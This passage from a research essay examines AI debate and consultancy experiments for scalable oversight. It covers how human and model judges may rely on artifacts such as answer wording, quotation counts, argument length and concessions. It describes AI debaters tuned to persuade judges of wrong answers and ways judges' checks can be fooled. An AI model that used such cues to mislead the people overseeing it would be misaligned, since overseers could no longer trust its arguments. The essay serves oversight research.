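Khan and colleagues gave their judges far fewer revealed answers. In the training week, each person answered 24 questions and saw the correct answer after each one. The questions came from an easier set about magazine articles, so judges never saw an answer to the harder story questions used in the main test. They were split equally among four protocols, two of them debates, so each person judged only 12 debates. For a cue with a validity of 0.7 that appears only in debates, the ideal observer would finish training with odds of less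 than 3 to 1.

Withholding answers slows learning but doesn't necessarily stop it, because a judge can treat her own confident verdicts as if they were the answers. If she is right 88% of the time, as these judges were in debates, and her mistakes are unrelated to the cue, a cue with a true validity of 0.7 will appear to have a validity of about 0.65. The ideal observer would then need about 64 debates instead of 36. The judges in this project each made a few hundred judgments, which was enough. If a judge already follows the cue, her verdicts will agree with it whether or not they are right, and she may become more sure of it without any new evidence.

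These are calculations about what judges could have learned. Neither study reports whether judges relied more on any cue as they gained practice. To find out, researchers would have to record the cues in each debate and compare their influence on a judge's early and late verdicts. The best two New York judges made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, and every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Without a measure of cue use, we can't tell how much of this accuracy came from judging skill and how much from familiarity with the setting.

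### Steady accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiments

The closest thing to a learning curve comes from Khan and colleagues, who ran seven smaller experiments before their main test. In the six that included static debates and in the main test, judges' accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92%. If judges had been learning helpful artifacts over the series, one might expect their accuracy to climb, so these results are some evidence against a large cumulative effect.

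It is weak evidence, though, because almost everything else changed at the same time. In the first experiment, an older version of GPT-4 wrote the arguments, with no selection or revision. Later experiments used GPT-4-Turbo and selected or revised its arguments. The instructions and word limits also changed, and each experiment used new questions. If the questions became harder while the judges became better at spotting cues, the two changes could cancel out.

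The experiments were also too small to reveal a modest trend. The second produced 152 judgments. If about half were of debates, the standard error would be nearly four percentage points, so two experiments of that size could easily differ by five points by chance. A judge can also keep the same accuracy while gradually switching from following the arguments to counting quotations, if counting works about as well as reading did.

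The last experiment in the project began in January 2024, after the judges had spent about two months with GPT-4 models. It used two weaker sets of debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, and accuracy in debate was lower than in any of the GPT-4 experiments. Khan and colleagues attribute the drop to the debaters' lack of skill. That explanation seems sufficient, because AI judges, which had no practice to draw on, were also less accurate when the debaters were weaker. We would also expect a drop if the human judges had learned cues that worked only for GPT-4, but that isn't needed to explain the result.

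### Whether learned cues carry over

Better evidence comes from experiments in which people practise telling two things apart and then try a changed version of the task. In *Learning to Detect Deception* (1984), Zuckerman, Koestner and Alton had people judge several messages from the same speaker and told them which were lies. This feedback made people better at judging that speaker but not other speakers, so they had apparently learned how one person lies. A judge in a small group of regular debaters, or one who sees hundreds of arguments by the same AI model, is in a similar position.

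Feedback sometimes has broader effects. Porter, Woodworth and Birt (2000) trained 32 Canadian parole officers, who judged the honesty of six videotaped people before the training and six after. Five weeks later, 20 of the officers returned for more training and another 12 tapes. Their accuracy rose from 40.4% on the first set of tapes to 76.7% on the last, even though each set showed different people. Students who had no feedback reached 62.5% on the last set, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier tapes. Each set contained only six speakers, which makes the percentages unstable.

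Even when accuracy rises, cue learning may not be the cause. Stephen Porter and colleagues suggested that feedback could help people detect valid cues, but could also just make them judge more carefully. In 2007, Porter and other collaborators tried to separate these explanations by giving some people accurate feedback and others false feedback. Neither group improved, so judges who see the answers may not be learning from them.

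People do seem to learn an AI system's habits when the system fails in a regular way. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked people to decide repeatedly whether to accept a program's recommendation or do the task themselves. The program's mistakes followed a pattern in the visible features of each case, so people could learn when to overrule it. The researchers then replaced it with a more accurate version. When the new version made mistakes where the old one had been reliable, the person and program together could do worse than before, because participants still overruled the program where the old version had failed and trusted it where the new one did. This is the clearest parallel to a judge who learns one debater's weaknesses and then meets its successor. The participants could recover with further feedback, which a supervisor may not have.

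Spotting machine-written text is a task closer to judging arguments, and the results of experiments on it have changed over time. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, found that untrained people did no better than chance at telling text by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, from human writing. The researchers also tried training people briefly with instructions, annotated examples or pairs of texts. The best of these three methods raised accuracy to only 55%, and the improvement was not significant across the stories, news articles and recipes tested.

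Longer practice with immediate feedback worked better in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts, or at least learn when they can't* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 254 native speakers of Czech read pairs of texts and said which one a person had written. One group saw the answer after every pair, much as in the New York study, while the other learned nothing until the end. Those who saw the answer after every pair became significantly more accurate, and their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. Many participants had started with false ideas about machine writing, for example about how rigid its style would be. GPT-4o wrote all the machine texts, so the experiment shows that people can learn one model's style from feedback, but not whether they would recognise another's.

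Some learned cues survive a change of model. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked people to classify 300 articles as human-written or AI-generated. The majority vote of five people who often used AI models was wrong about only one article, even though the AI texts came from several models and some had been rewritten to disguise their origin. These five had no special training or feedback in the experiment. They looked for words that AI models overuse, but also considered how formal, original and clear the writing was. They had learned from ordinary use on many subjects, which is much more varied than a few dozen debates about old science fiction. That experience also taught them to recognise who wrote a text, which is a different skill from judging whether it is true, as a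 debate judge must.

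## Cues in the questions, answer order and procedure

A judge can pick up some cues before the debate begins. Michael and colleagues reproduce a debate about "The Avenger", a story in which a superhuman called Robert kills the scientist Peter. The question asks what we can understand about the opening scene by the end of the passage. One answer is that Robert, although logical, feels emotional about the killing and is at odds with himself. The other is that his cold logic has won him over completely. People who took many reading tests at school may lean towards the first answer without knowing anything about the story, because it is nearly twice as long and describes the sort of inner conflict that literature teachers like to ask about. The second answer also contains the word "completely", which is hard to justify from a text.

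The first answer was correct. The judge began at 50%, read one round of arguments and ended the debate with 70% on the wrong answer. Someone who had ignored the debate and chosen an answer based on the wording would have done better.

### What the wording of the answers gives away

Education researchers call the ability to use such signs test-wiseness. In *An Analysis of Test-Wiseness*, Millman, Bishop and Ebel (1965) defined it as the capacity to use the features of a test, or of the testing situation, to get a high score, and treated it as separate from knowledge of the subject. A judge who learns an artifact is becoming test-wise in this sense.

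Writers leave such signs because they have to defend the right answer against complaints. A careful writer adds qualifications and details until nobody can dispute it, while a wrong answer only has to be tempting, so the right answer may end up longer and more specific. The longer answer is correct in three of four questions taken from the sessions that Michael and colleagues reproduce. Four hand-picked questions can't establish a pattern, but the answers to QuALITY's training and development questions are public, so researchers could calculate the cue validity of length, and of words like "completely", for thousands of questions.

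The classic evidence that people can answer reading questions without the passages comes from the SAT, the American college entrance test. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave students the questions and answer options but not the passages, and the students scored well above chance. Freedle and Kostin (1994) replied in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* that features of the passages help predict how hard the questions are, so people who have a passage do use it. Both findings can be true, because a test can measure reading in people who have the text and still let people without it guess better than chance. A debate judge never has the text, so Freedle and Kostin's reply is less reassuring for debate experiments than for the SAT.

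Pang and colleagues ran the same kind of check on QuALITY, with language models in place of students. They trained the models on the questions and answer options without the stories and articles. The best model answered 43.3% of all test questions and 38.2% of the HARD ones correctly, where guessing among four options would give 25%. It had first been trained on RACE, a collection of about 88,000 questions from school reading exams. Without that training, the same model reached only 35.2% on the HARD questions. Because training uses the right answers, the best model resembles a judge who has had feedback on thousands of questions, many from a different test.

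The model can't have relied much on the habits of individual writers, because few people wrote both training and test questions. Either the writers shared habits, or the model used general knowledge about how stories and articles tend to go. Shared habits are plausible, since all 22 writers worked for the same bonus and learned after each round which of their questions had fooled hurried readers.

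Debate judges choose between two options, so these percentages need converting. Suppose the model could identify the answer to a fraction *k* of the HARD questions and guessed blindly on the rest. Then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.382

which gives *k* ≈ 0.18. With two options, the same model would be right on *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, or about 59% of questions. The true figure is probably lower, because debate researchers keep the most tempting wrong option and drop the ones that are easiest to reject.

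One of QuALITY's easier questions shows how the number of answer options can affect the clues available to a judge. It asks why a magazine writer tells a story about his vehicle. Two options say he wants to talk about how fast he drives or about safe driving speeds. The other two say he is making a point about what has the most impact on the economy or about how many things affect unemployment. A test-wise reader discards the first two immediately, since a question like this usually asks for the larger point. The right answer is the one about the economy, so if the best distractor is the one about unemployment, the two-option version contains no such clue. Khan and colleagues took their training questions from articles in the same magazine, *Slate*, so their judges had at least some chance to learn how QuALITY's question writers think.

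### Shortcuts and legitimate inference

Answering without the text doesn't always mean exploiting a quirk. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tries to detect when it does. The tool shows three language models only the answer options, and they choose an answer and guess the question. Another model compares the guessed question with the real one. The tool reports a shortcut only when the models choose the correct answer but guess the wrong question.

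In their example, the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. It might instead detect that the other three don't break down, infer that the question is probably about recycling, and choose the can for that reason. Then it has worked out the question and answered it properly.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% of the items contained a shortcut by this definition. In HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense with machine-written wrong answers, the tool flagged 31%. The tool's labels agreed with human labels 82% of the time on a sample of 271 items. It can also miss shortcuts, since a model might guess the question correctly and still choose its answer by the wording.

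These rates don't apply directly to debate experiments, because QuALITY was not among the 12 collections that Balepur and colleagues examined and a debate judge always sees the question, but the same distinction does apply. Michael and colleagues reproduce a consultancy about "Muck Man", a story in which people can have their bodies altered to become "changelings". The judge had to decide whether the main benefit was superhuman powers or efficient labour and reduced prison sentences. A judge could favour the second answer by thinking about why a society would create such a scheme, which is ordinary reasoning that would be useful elsewhere. She could also favour it because it seems too odd for a writer to have invented as a wrong answer, but that method works only when somebody has written a wrong answer to go with the right one.

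Removing these cues by editing the options is difficult. Khan and colleagues reviewed their questions by hand and dropped any with options such as "none of the above", which make no sense when only two answers remain. More extensive repairs can weaken one cue that judges might use and strengthen another. Balepur and colleagues found that GoldenSwag, a corrected version of HellaSwag, has fewer items whose options differ noticeably in length (43%, down from 52%) but more items with a grammatical mismatch between question and options (79%, up from 68%).

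### What practised judges can guess without a debate

In January 2024, after eight experiments with debates and consultancies, Khan and colleagues gave human judges 24 new questions with two answers each and no arguments or other text to read. The judges chose the right answer in 60% of 480 judgments. Language models scored 48% without arguments, apparently on a different set of questions.

The judges who made these guesses had almost certainly taken part in the earlier experiments. Khan and colleagues assigned each experiment to all their judges, and 480 judgments on 24 questions comes to 20 per question, which fits a pool of 21. Each judge had already made about 158 judgments in the first eight experiments, on top of the training and screening. The 60% therefore comes from people with months of exposure to these questions, and newcomers might have scored lower.

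It is also a less certain number than 480 judgments would suggest. If the judgments were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 480) ≈ 0.022

or about 2 percentage points, and 60% would be far above chance. But if one of two answers sounds right, it sounds right to most of the people who read it, so twenty judgments on one question contain much less information than twenty judgments on twenty questions. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of judgments per question and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 20 judgments per question and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the variance is 6.7 times as large. The standard error rises to about 6 points, as if there had been only 72 independent judgments.

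| Assumed correlation | Standard error | 95% range for the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 points | 56% to 64% |
| 0.1 | 3.8 points | 53% to 67% |
| 0.3 | 5.8 points | 49% to 71% |

If the correlation is 0.3, the result is barely compatible with blind guessing, but also compatible with judges being able to find the right answer from the wording 70% of the time. The 0.3 is assumed, but Khan and colleagues could calculate the actual correlation from their records. The gap between people and models is no more certain. If the models answered 47 questions, the number in the main test, their score has a standard error of about 7 points, and a 12-point gap would be only about 1.3 times its own standard error.

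If the judges really were better than chance, they may have used common sense about what happens in stories, or habits from their own school tests. They may also have learned from earlier sessions which type of answer tends to win, by treating their own confident verdicts as feedback. The result is still a little surprising, because the hurried readers whose mistakes defined the HARD questions saw the question and options before the story. An answer that sounds right to most people should therefore often be wrong on those questions, though practised judges could have learned to allow for that.

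Repeating the experiment with new people and the same 24 questions would show whether practice mattered. A simpler first step would be to read the explanations that the platform required with every judgment. One such as "this answer is more specific" would be easy to recognise.

### Opening credences in the New York study

In the New York study, judges stated a probability for each answer before reading any arguments. It was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%. Michael and colleagues conclude that judges could almost never guess the answer from prior knowledge, because the stories are fiction.

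These numbers show that judges rarely felt confident, but a judge can say 50% and still be able to guess better than chance. The score depended only on the final probability, so a judge gained nothing by studying the two answers at the start. Even if the opening probability had counted, the reward for effort would have been tiny. Suppose a judge could find the right answer 60% of the time from the wording. By stating 60% instead of 50%, she would improve her average score from −1 to

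0.6 × log₂(0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4) ≈ −0.97

The gain of 0.03 is smaller than the 0.05 penalty for continuing the debate by one round, so typing 50% and starting to read was the sensible choice.

The judge in the "Muck Man" consultancy wrote down more than most. Before the adviser had said anything, the judge remarked that superhuman powers seemed more likely in general, but that the existence of the question pointed towards the other answer, which seemed clever and less likely to be a distractor the author had made up. This guess, based on a theory about question writers, was correct. Because the judge gave it only 55%, in the statistics it counts among the 91% of debates and consultancies in which the judge seemed to know nothing about the answer.

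Another judge began an AI debate about "The Cool War" with 60% confidence in the scapegoat answer, because it seemed "more like a government tactic". After several rounds, the judge complained that the arguments had become circular and finished at 65%. The debate counts as a success because the verdict was correct, but the arguments had raised the judge's confidence by only five points.

A forced choice would be more informative than an opening probability. Khan and colleagues' platform did not accept 50% as a response, so judges had to favor one answer, and a weak hunch affected accuracy as much as a strong one. This could explain why judges seem to have some ability to guess in one study and almost none in the other, even if the judges in both studies were equally good at guessing.

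### Predicting what the question writer marked

The "Muck Man" judge was doing the task the New York team had set, which was to find the answer that the question writer had marked as correct. The marked answer can differ from what the story says. One question, on the story "Rx", asks for the specialties of the Red and Green Doctors, with the options "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". The debater defending "Blood, Brain" opened by admitting that neither was right, because the story says that the two services represent medicine and surgery, and then argued about what the writer might have been thinking. The opponent claimed that the doctors had no specialties and split their tasks. The judge, who admitted to being deeply confused, gave 60% to "Unknown", which was the marked answer. The judge therefore received credit for a correct verdict, even though the losing debater had described the story accurately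 and the winner had not.

After each debate, the debaters, who had read the story, rated whether the answer marked as correct really was. They called it a toss-up 10% of the time and leaned towards calling it wrong another 3%. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimate that a judge who knew the whole story would agree with the marked answers about 92.5% of the time. They add that the true figure could be higher, since people can sometimes guess the intended answer even when they think it is mistaken.

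The two best judges did better than 92.5%, with no mistakes in 36 human debates. If each marked answer had a 7.5% chance of differing from the truth, a judge who always found the truth would match all 36 marked answers about 6% of the time (0.925³⁶ ≈ 0.06). These judges stand out because they had the best results in the group, so luck could reasonably explain their record, as could a good sense of what question writers have in mind.

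Judges also reasoned about the wrong answer. In the consultancy about "The Cool War", the judge asked the adviser what evidence a dishonest debater would use for the other side, assuming there must be some. The team's shared advice warned dishonest advisers that if they say the story contains nothing in favour of the other answer, a judge may wonder why anyone offered it as an option. Judges can soundly infer that the other answer has some support in QuALITY, because both the writers and the debate researchers favoured tempting wrong options.

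Judges would have much less basis for this reasoning outside the experiment. A person who asks an AI system a question hasn't prepared a tempting wrong answer, and a system that argues for a false answer may have no evidence for it. Michael and colleagues recognise that their standard would not carry over, and write that a deployed debate system would have to settle ambiguities by considering the user's situation and reasons for asking. The debaters could learn these from a profile, infer them from hints or ask about them directly. Knowledge of question writers is thus a legitimate part of the task in the New York study but also an artifact, because its value comes from how the researchers built the task. Judges' 84% accuracy in human debates includes whatever this knowledge contributed.

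### Answer position and reply time

Other cues come from how researchers run the sessions. The simplest is the position of the right answer. If it came first more often than second, judges who received feedback would soon learn to choose the first answer. Both founding studies prevented this by randomizing the order. The New York team also had both debaters write their opening statements at the same time, partly to keep either from framing the discussion by going first, and partly to make a dishonest debater invent a story without seeing the honest debater's statement.

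Randomizing the answer order makes position useless as a cue, but judges can still prefer one position. Khan and colleagues found that people showed little position bias when they had arguments to read and noticeably more when they had only the question and two answers, probably because people with nothing else to go on tend to fall back on habit. Some of the model judges had a much stronger bias. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes chose an answer with more than 98% confidence, then chose the other one just as confidently when the researchers swapped the order.

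This bias can't explain the 60% baseline, because when the order is random, choosing by position is right only half the time. It would hide some of the judges' ability. If they had chosen by position in one case out of five, they must have been right in 62.5% of the rest to reach 60% overall. The model judges saw each debate in both orders, but this doesn't work with people because they remember what they have read. A human study has to rely on random order and enough judgments for position preferences to cancel out.

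Reply time is harder to control. The New York team removed this cue from debates by showing both speeches together, but this requires two debaters. In a consultancy, the judge waits for a single adviser, and a long wait might mean that the adviser is struggling to build a false case. The cue was probably weak, because participants could log in whenever they liked and most delays must have had ordinary causes. Researchers could remove the cue by releasing every reply after the same delay. Judges in Khan and colleagues' static sessions saw only finished transcripts, so they could not see how long replies took.

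### Repeated stories and familiar debaters

One question about a story can help a judge answer another question about the same story. A judge who reads "Why did Pashkov sell small arms to the Cubans?" learns that he did sell them, which might help with another question about Pashkov. With feedback, the judge also learns his motive. Both teams followed a rule of one question per story, which prevents this. The New York team also waited until all the participants had finished with a story before discussing it in its review meetings.

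The rule uses up questions quickly. Khan and colleagues had 200 suitable questions for all their human experiments. They could use 691 with model judges, including up to five about the same story, because those judges don't remember earlier sessions.

A judge will also meet questions by the same writer about different stories, because each writer worked through between 6 and 30 texts in every round. But she doesn't see the writer's name, and the 191 questions in Khan and colleagues' first eight experiments average fewer than nine per writer. Habits that most of the writers share would therefore be much easier to learn than the habits of one. To rule out both kinds of learning, researchers would have to test judges on questions by people who had no part in the original collection.

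Familiar debaters are a similar problem, because judges may know their writing style even when their names are hidden. One debater in "The Cool War" begins a speech with "Judge are u serious?", and a regular judge in the New York group might well recognise the writer.

Researchers could check whether this matters by comparing judges' accuracy in sessions where they guessed identity correctly on the feedback form with their accuracy in the others, although judges who recognise people may simply be more experienced. A larger pool of debaters would reduce the problem. Khan and colleagues removed personal differences between the two sides by having copies of the same model argue both answers.

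### Leaks through instructions and assignment

Researchers can also reveal the answer through the instructions they give to debaters. Khan and colleagues tried giving the incorrect side its own prompt, with tips on how to deceive. They decided against it, partly because different prompts could cause subtle differences in behaviour, which a judge might notice. In their experiments, both debaters received the same instructions apart from the answer each had to defend.

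Old transcripts also reveal the previous judge's opinion. When Khan and colleagues trained a model to judge the New York debates, they deleted the human judge's final comment because it often showed which answer the judge was leaning towards. Anyone who shows old debates to new human judges should probably also remove the original judge's stated probabilities. The original judges were usually right, so a new judge who copied their final leaning would do very well without evaluating the arguments.

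The last leak comes from too much tidiness. In consultancy, the adviser should defend the right answer half the time, and a researcher might arrange this by giving each judge exactly five correct and five incorrect advisers. A judge who knows this and sees the answer after each session can count. If four of the first five advisers were defending the right answer, only one of the remaining five is, and she should distrust them all. The best counting strategy for 2*n* consultancies, with *n* of each type, gives on average

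*n* + ½ × [4ⁿ / C(2*n*, *n*) − 1]

correct verdicts, where C(2*n*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose which *n* of the 2*n* advisers are correct. For ten consultancies this is about 6.5, so the judge would be right 65% of the time without reading anything. For twenty it is 62%. Without feedback, she would have to count her own verdicts instead, which would work less well but could still influence her.

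Khan and colleagues assigned each adviser's side at random so that judges couldn't predict the next assignment from earlier ones. This meant some judges met more dishonest advisers than others. To keep this from distorting the results, the researchers calculated accuracy separately for correct and incorrect advisers and averaged the two figures. In debates, the position of the correct answer also has to be set at random each time, or judges could try to predict it by counting how often the first answer had been right. Some judges will still expect honest and dishonest advisers to even out and start to distrust advisers after agreeing with several in a row, but with random assignment this habit can't improve their accuracy.

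## Cues in quotations, argument length, style and concessions

Once the debaters start to argue, the judge has much more information than the wording of two answers. In the debate about "The Cool War" that Michael and colleagues reproduce, the judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer after the first round because one debater's evidence seemed not to mention weapons, which looked "a little sketchy". The debater had actually quoted a passage about a cache of small arms, and the judge noticed this a round later and apologised. Asking whether a quotation bears on the question is good judging, though this judge had misread the quotation. But judges can also draw conclusions from the amount of quotation, the length of a speech or the manner of a reply, and those habits may not work with different debaters.

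### How much each side quotes

The New York group warned judges about AI arguments with very few quotations and about quotations unrelated to the argument around them. It treated both as signs of dishonesty, because the models are "bad at spin". Checking relevance would still help against a liar who quotes a great deal.

If counting works, the correct side should usually quote more than the incorrect side. Michael and colleagues give quotation rates for each type of session, with both sides combined:

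| Session | New quotation per round (limit 500 characters) | All text per round (limit 1,500 characters) | Share of quotation that repeated earlier quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 362 | 1,319 | 3% |
| Human consultancy | 402 | 1,004 | 2% |
| GPT-4 debate | 127 | 1,188 | 35% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 169 | 926 | 26% |

GPT-4 quoted much less than people did and repeated itself much more, but these rates don't show whether it quoted less when it was lying. In human debates, an average of 362 quoted characters for the pair could mean that the correct side always used its full 250 and the incorrect side only 112, in which case a judge could identify the right answer every time from the count. It could also mean that both sides always quoted 181, or that the incorrect side quoted more.

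Separate averages for the two sides would not be enough either, because calculating a cue's validity requires comparing the sides within each debate. Suppose the correct side quotes 200 characters more than its opponent in three debates out of ten, and 20 characters fewer in the other seven. On average it quotes 46 characters more, but the cue "trust the side that quotes more" has a validity of only 0.3. The New York team released its data, so comparing the sides in each debate would not take long.

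Human debaters used about 72% of their quotation allowance, so the limit left room for the two sides to quote different amounts.

Human advisers in consultancy quoted more per round than two debaters did together. Michael and colleagues suggest this is because judges have no reason to trust an adviser's unsupported claims, whereas a debater's claim gains some credibility when the opponent fails to refute it. In the group reviews, judges were also told to push advisers for lots of evidence. Dishonest advisers have good reason to meet that demand, so the number of quotations is likely to become less informative as judges rely on it more.

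### What judges say about quotations

After their fourth human experiment, Khan and colleagues sent their judges a questionnaire. Sixteen of the 21 replied, and 13 of those (81%) said they mostly relied on quotations to decide. This is the most direct evidence that human judges use quotations, but it is hard to interpret, because a judge who studies what each quoted sentence proves and a judge who looks for the side with more green text would both agree with the statement.

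These judges' mistakes in the main test fit what they said. Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every wrong verdict. In 67% of those from debates, the correct debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing a sentence that would have settled the question. In another 26%, the answer was difficult to demonstrate by quotation. Judges who depend on quotations should fail in cases like these, but judges who depend on good arguments would fail in many of them too. The team also didn't code the debates that judges got right, so we can't tell how much more common poor quotation was in the failures.

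Khan and colleagues also tested what quotations contribute by comparing debates in which debaters could only quote, only argue, or do both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because a debater with no need to quote can lie more freely. It was much higher with quotations alone than with both, so the debaters' own words helped the incorrect side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, and people might respond differently. The result also doesn't show whether the judge relied on what the quotations said or on how many there were, because a debater who can only quote still reveals how much there is to quote.

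Another test, again with a language model as the judge, came closer to isolating a surface cue. The team took finished debates on 150 questions and changed only the marks that showed whether software had verified each quotation. With the original instructions, the model's accuracy hardly changed. After the team rewrote the instructions to stress verification, the marks alone could change the verdict: accuracy was high when the incorrect side's quotations lost their verified status and low when the correct side's did. The same method would work with human judges, for example by removing some of one side's quotations and counting how many verdicts changed.

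The number of quotations may also reflect a debater's ability more than its honesty. Khan and colleagues found that stronger AI debaters used more verified quotations and longer ones, while weaker debaters invented or repeated more quotations. A judge who sees both strong and weak debaters might therefore learn to trust heavy quotation because it correlates with ability. This habit would be little help when copies of the same model argue both sides.

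Researchers have good evidence, mostly from what judges say, that judges pay attention to quotations. They have not established that the correct side quotes more, or that judges come to rely on the number of quotations with practice. The advice from the New York reviews shows how a group can pass on such a rule without testing it.

### Longer arguments

Early in their project, Khan and colleagues tried to improve arguments by having another model criticise them and the debater then revise them. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so the team couldn't tell whether the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, preferred them for their quality or their length.

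Khan and colleagues created six debaters by telling Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. The debaters competed in a tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They were scored with Elo ratings, a chess system in which players gain more points for beating stronger opponents. Ratings rose noticeably with the word count. Some of this preference could have been reasonable, because longer arguments can contain more evidence, but the researchers concluded that the judge also favoured long arguments that were worse.

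They then asked debaters for 100 words per argument and rejected anything shorter than 70 or longer than 150. These limits made length a much weaker cue but didn't remove it, since one side could still write twice as much as the other, although GPT-4-Turbo usually stayed close to the target. Researchers can also adjust for length statistically.

Khan and colleagues' fifth experiment tested whether human judges do better with longer arguments. It collected 578 judgments on 32 questions. Every argument had 80 to 110 words in one condition and 300 to 350 in the other. Since accuracy in static debate varied little across the series of experiments, tripling the length can't have made much difference to how often people found the right answer. But both debaters always had the same word range, so the experiment can't show whether people favour the side that writes more. To test that, researchers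 would have to give one side more words than the other.

A sixth experiment tested whether debate beat consultancy only because two debaters produce more text than one adviser. The team allowed advisers 300 words per argument and debaters 150, and debate still did better. These limits make the comparison between protocols fairer, but the experiment again does not measure differences between the two sides of a debate.

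In the questionnaire, 56% of judges said longer arguments made debates easier to judge, and 38% said length made no difference. A judge who finds short arguments frustrating may hold them against the debater, though an argument that is easier to judge isn't necessarily more convincing.

Judges in the New York study had less chance to use length as a cue, at least in human debates. The two debaters together used 88% of the characters available to them, so their arguments can't have differed greatly in length in most rounds. Michael and colleagues do not report which side wrote more. The evidence that judges favour longer arguments is strong only for model judges, and neither team measured whether people learn to do so.

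### Dishonest advisers who give themselves away

An argument's style is harder to measure than its length, but it probably mattered more in the New York sessions with GPT-4. Judges in those sessions did better when GPT-4 was lying (87%) than when it was honest (74%), the reverse of the pattern with human advisers.

Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge could tell which side GPT-4 was on by catching it in a clumsy lie or getting it to make a good case for the other answer. When GPT-4 was honest, it made no such mistake, and the judge could never be sure that it wasn't still hiding a lie. The advice from the group reviews included several ways to force a mistake. A judge could ask GPT-4 to summarise the whole story, because a model defending a wrong answer might give away the right one. The judge could also ask for the text surrounding a quotation, or describe how the other answer might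 be true and ask GPT-4 to disprove it.

This explains the high accuracy with dishonest advisers better than the low accuracy with honest ones. Suppose a lying GPT-4 gives itself away in 60% of consultancies and an honest one never seems to. When a judge sees no giveaway, the probability that the adviser is honest is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.71

so the judge should accept the adviser's answer. A judge who followed this rule would be right about every honest adviser and 60% of the dishonest ones. The actual judges did better with the dishonest advisers, so they must have rejected many honest ones for some other reason.

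One possible reason is that judges were more suspicious of GPT-4 in general. They accepted its answer in 74% of honest consultancies and 13% of dishonest ones, or about 44% overall if the two types were equally common. They accepted the human adviser's answer in 40% of dishonest consultancies. Their overall accuracy with human advisers was 74%, which implies that they accepted about 88% of the honest answers, or 64% of all answers. Since half the answers should have been accepted, judges trusted people too much and GPT-4 slightly too little.

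The advice about quotations could have contributed to this. GPT-4 quoted sparingly on average and often repeated itself. If it also quoted sparingly when it was honest, a judge who treated sparse quotation as a sign of lying would have rejected some honest advisers. This is an inference from the averages, and comparing the honest and dishonest transcripts would test it.

The samples are also small, with about 38 consultancies of each type. The 27-point gap between dishonest GPT-4 and dishonest human advisers is about three times its standard error, so we can be fairly confident that judges caught GPT-4's lies more often than people's. We can be much less confident that honest GPT-4 advisers were harder to judge than dishonest ones, because that 13-point gap has a standard error of about 9 points and could easily be chance.

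The advantage did not last once Khan and colleagues optimised their advisers for persuasion. Their human judges struggled with the incorrect advisers, and in 74% of wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of an incorrect adviser. The two studies used different people and instructions, so comparing them isn't a clean test of whether a habit learned on one set of dishonest advisers fails on another. But within about half a year of the New York sessions, a judge could no longer count on dishonest models to expose themselves under questioning.

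Style sometimes misled human judges. Michael and colleagues attribute about three of 24 wrong debate judgments and two of 25 wrong consultancy judgments to superficial behaviour. The category's name refers to judges who give too much weight to the honest debater's style, which suggests that these judges held the honest side's manner against it. Human judges therefore use style at least occasionally, but five mistakes are too few to show whether they learned to do so during the study.

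### Concessions and different prompts

The clearest cue is a concession, where a debater admits that its own answer is wrong or argues for the other one. Khan and colleagues found that models conceded much more often when they had to defend the incorrect answer, even when instructed not to. They attribute this to training that rewards honesty. A concession has a validity close to 1 because a debater with the right answer has little reason to abandon it. However, this cue helps only in debates where a concession occurs.

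Concessions make a protocol look better than it is. If the incorrect side concedes in a fraction *c* of debates, and judges are right in a fraction *a* of the others, accuracy is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

If *a* is 75% and debaters concede in one debate out of five, accuracy rises to 80%, although the judges have become no better at weighing arguments. Khan and colleagues note that a model that always conceded when defending the wrong answer would produce perfect accuracy, but would be useless in practice if it didn't know which answer was right. They therefore optimised their debaters for win rate rather than judge accuracy. Because a debater that concedes loses, this removes the incentive to tolerate concessions.

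Removing the concessions took a lot of work. Rewording a small part of the adviser's prompt caused concessions on another 3% of all questions. Asking models to revise their arguments after criticism also led to more concessions, because critics could make demands that no one defending a false answer could meet. The team told critics to be constructive, reminded debaters of their assigned answer and allowed them to ignore criticism that would weaken their case.

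A less obvious leak was that revised arguments sometimes mentioned the critique, which the judge was not supposed to know about. The incorrect side seemed to mention it more often, so a judge who had never heard of the revision process could still have learned to associate the word "critique" with wrong answers. The team filtered out arguments that contained the word. The cue is an unusually clear example of an artifact because it came entirely from the procedure for writing the arguments.

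The separate prompt that Khan and colleagues tried for the incorrect side caused a more obvious leak. It was meant to make the debater better at lying, but judge accuracy improved, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. Giving both sides the same instructions prevents this kind of leak, but a model may still behave differently when its assigned answer is hard to defend.

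Concessions do occur, and they vary with small details of a prompt. Judges need little practice to use them, because the conclusion is obvious when a debater abandons its answer. Judges would need feedback to learn subtler cues, such as a stray mention of a critique. Khan and colleagues removed the ones they found, so nobody knows how quickly judges would have learned them.

### Two pilots with computer code

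A team at New York University later tried to create a wider gap between judges and debaters by asking people who couldn't program to judge arguments about code. Each question showed a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to pick the correct output. GPT-4 had written the wrong outputs. Two models argued in debates and one in consultancies, and judges could search the web.

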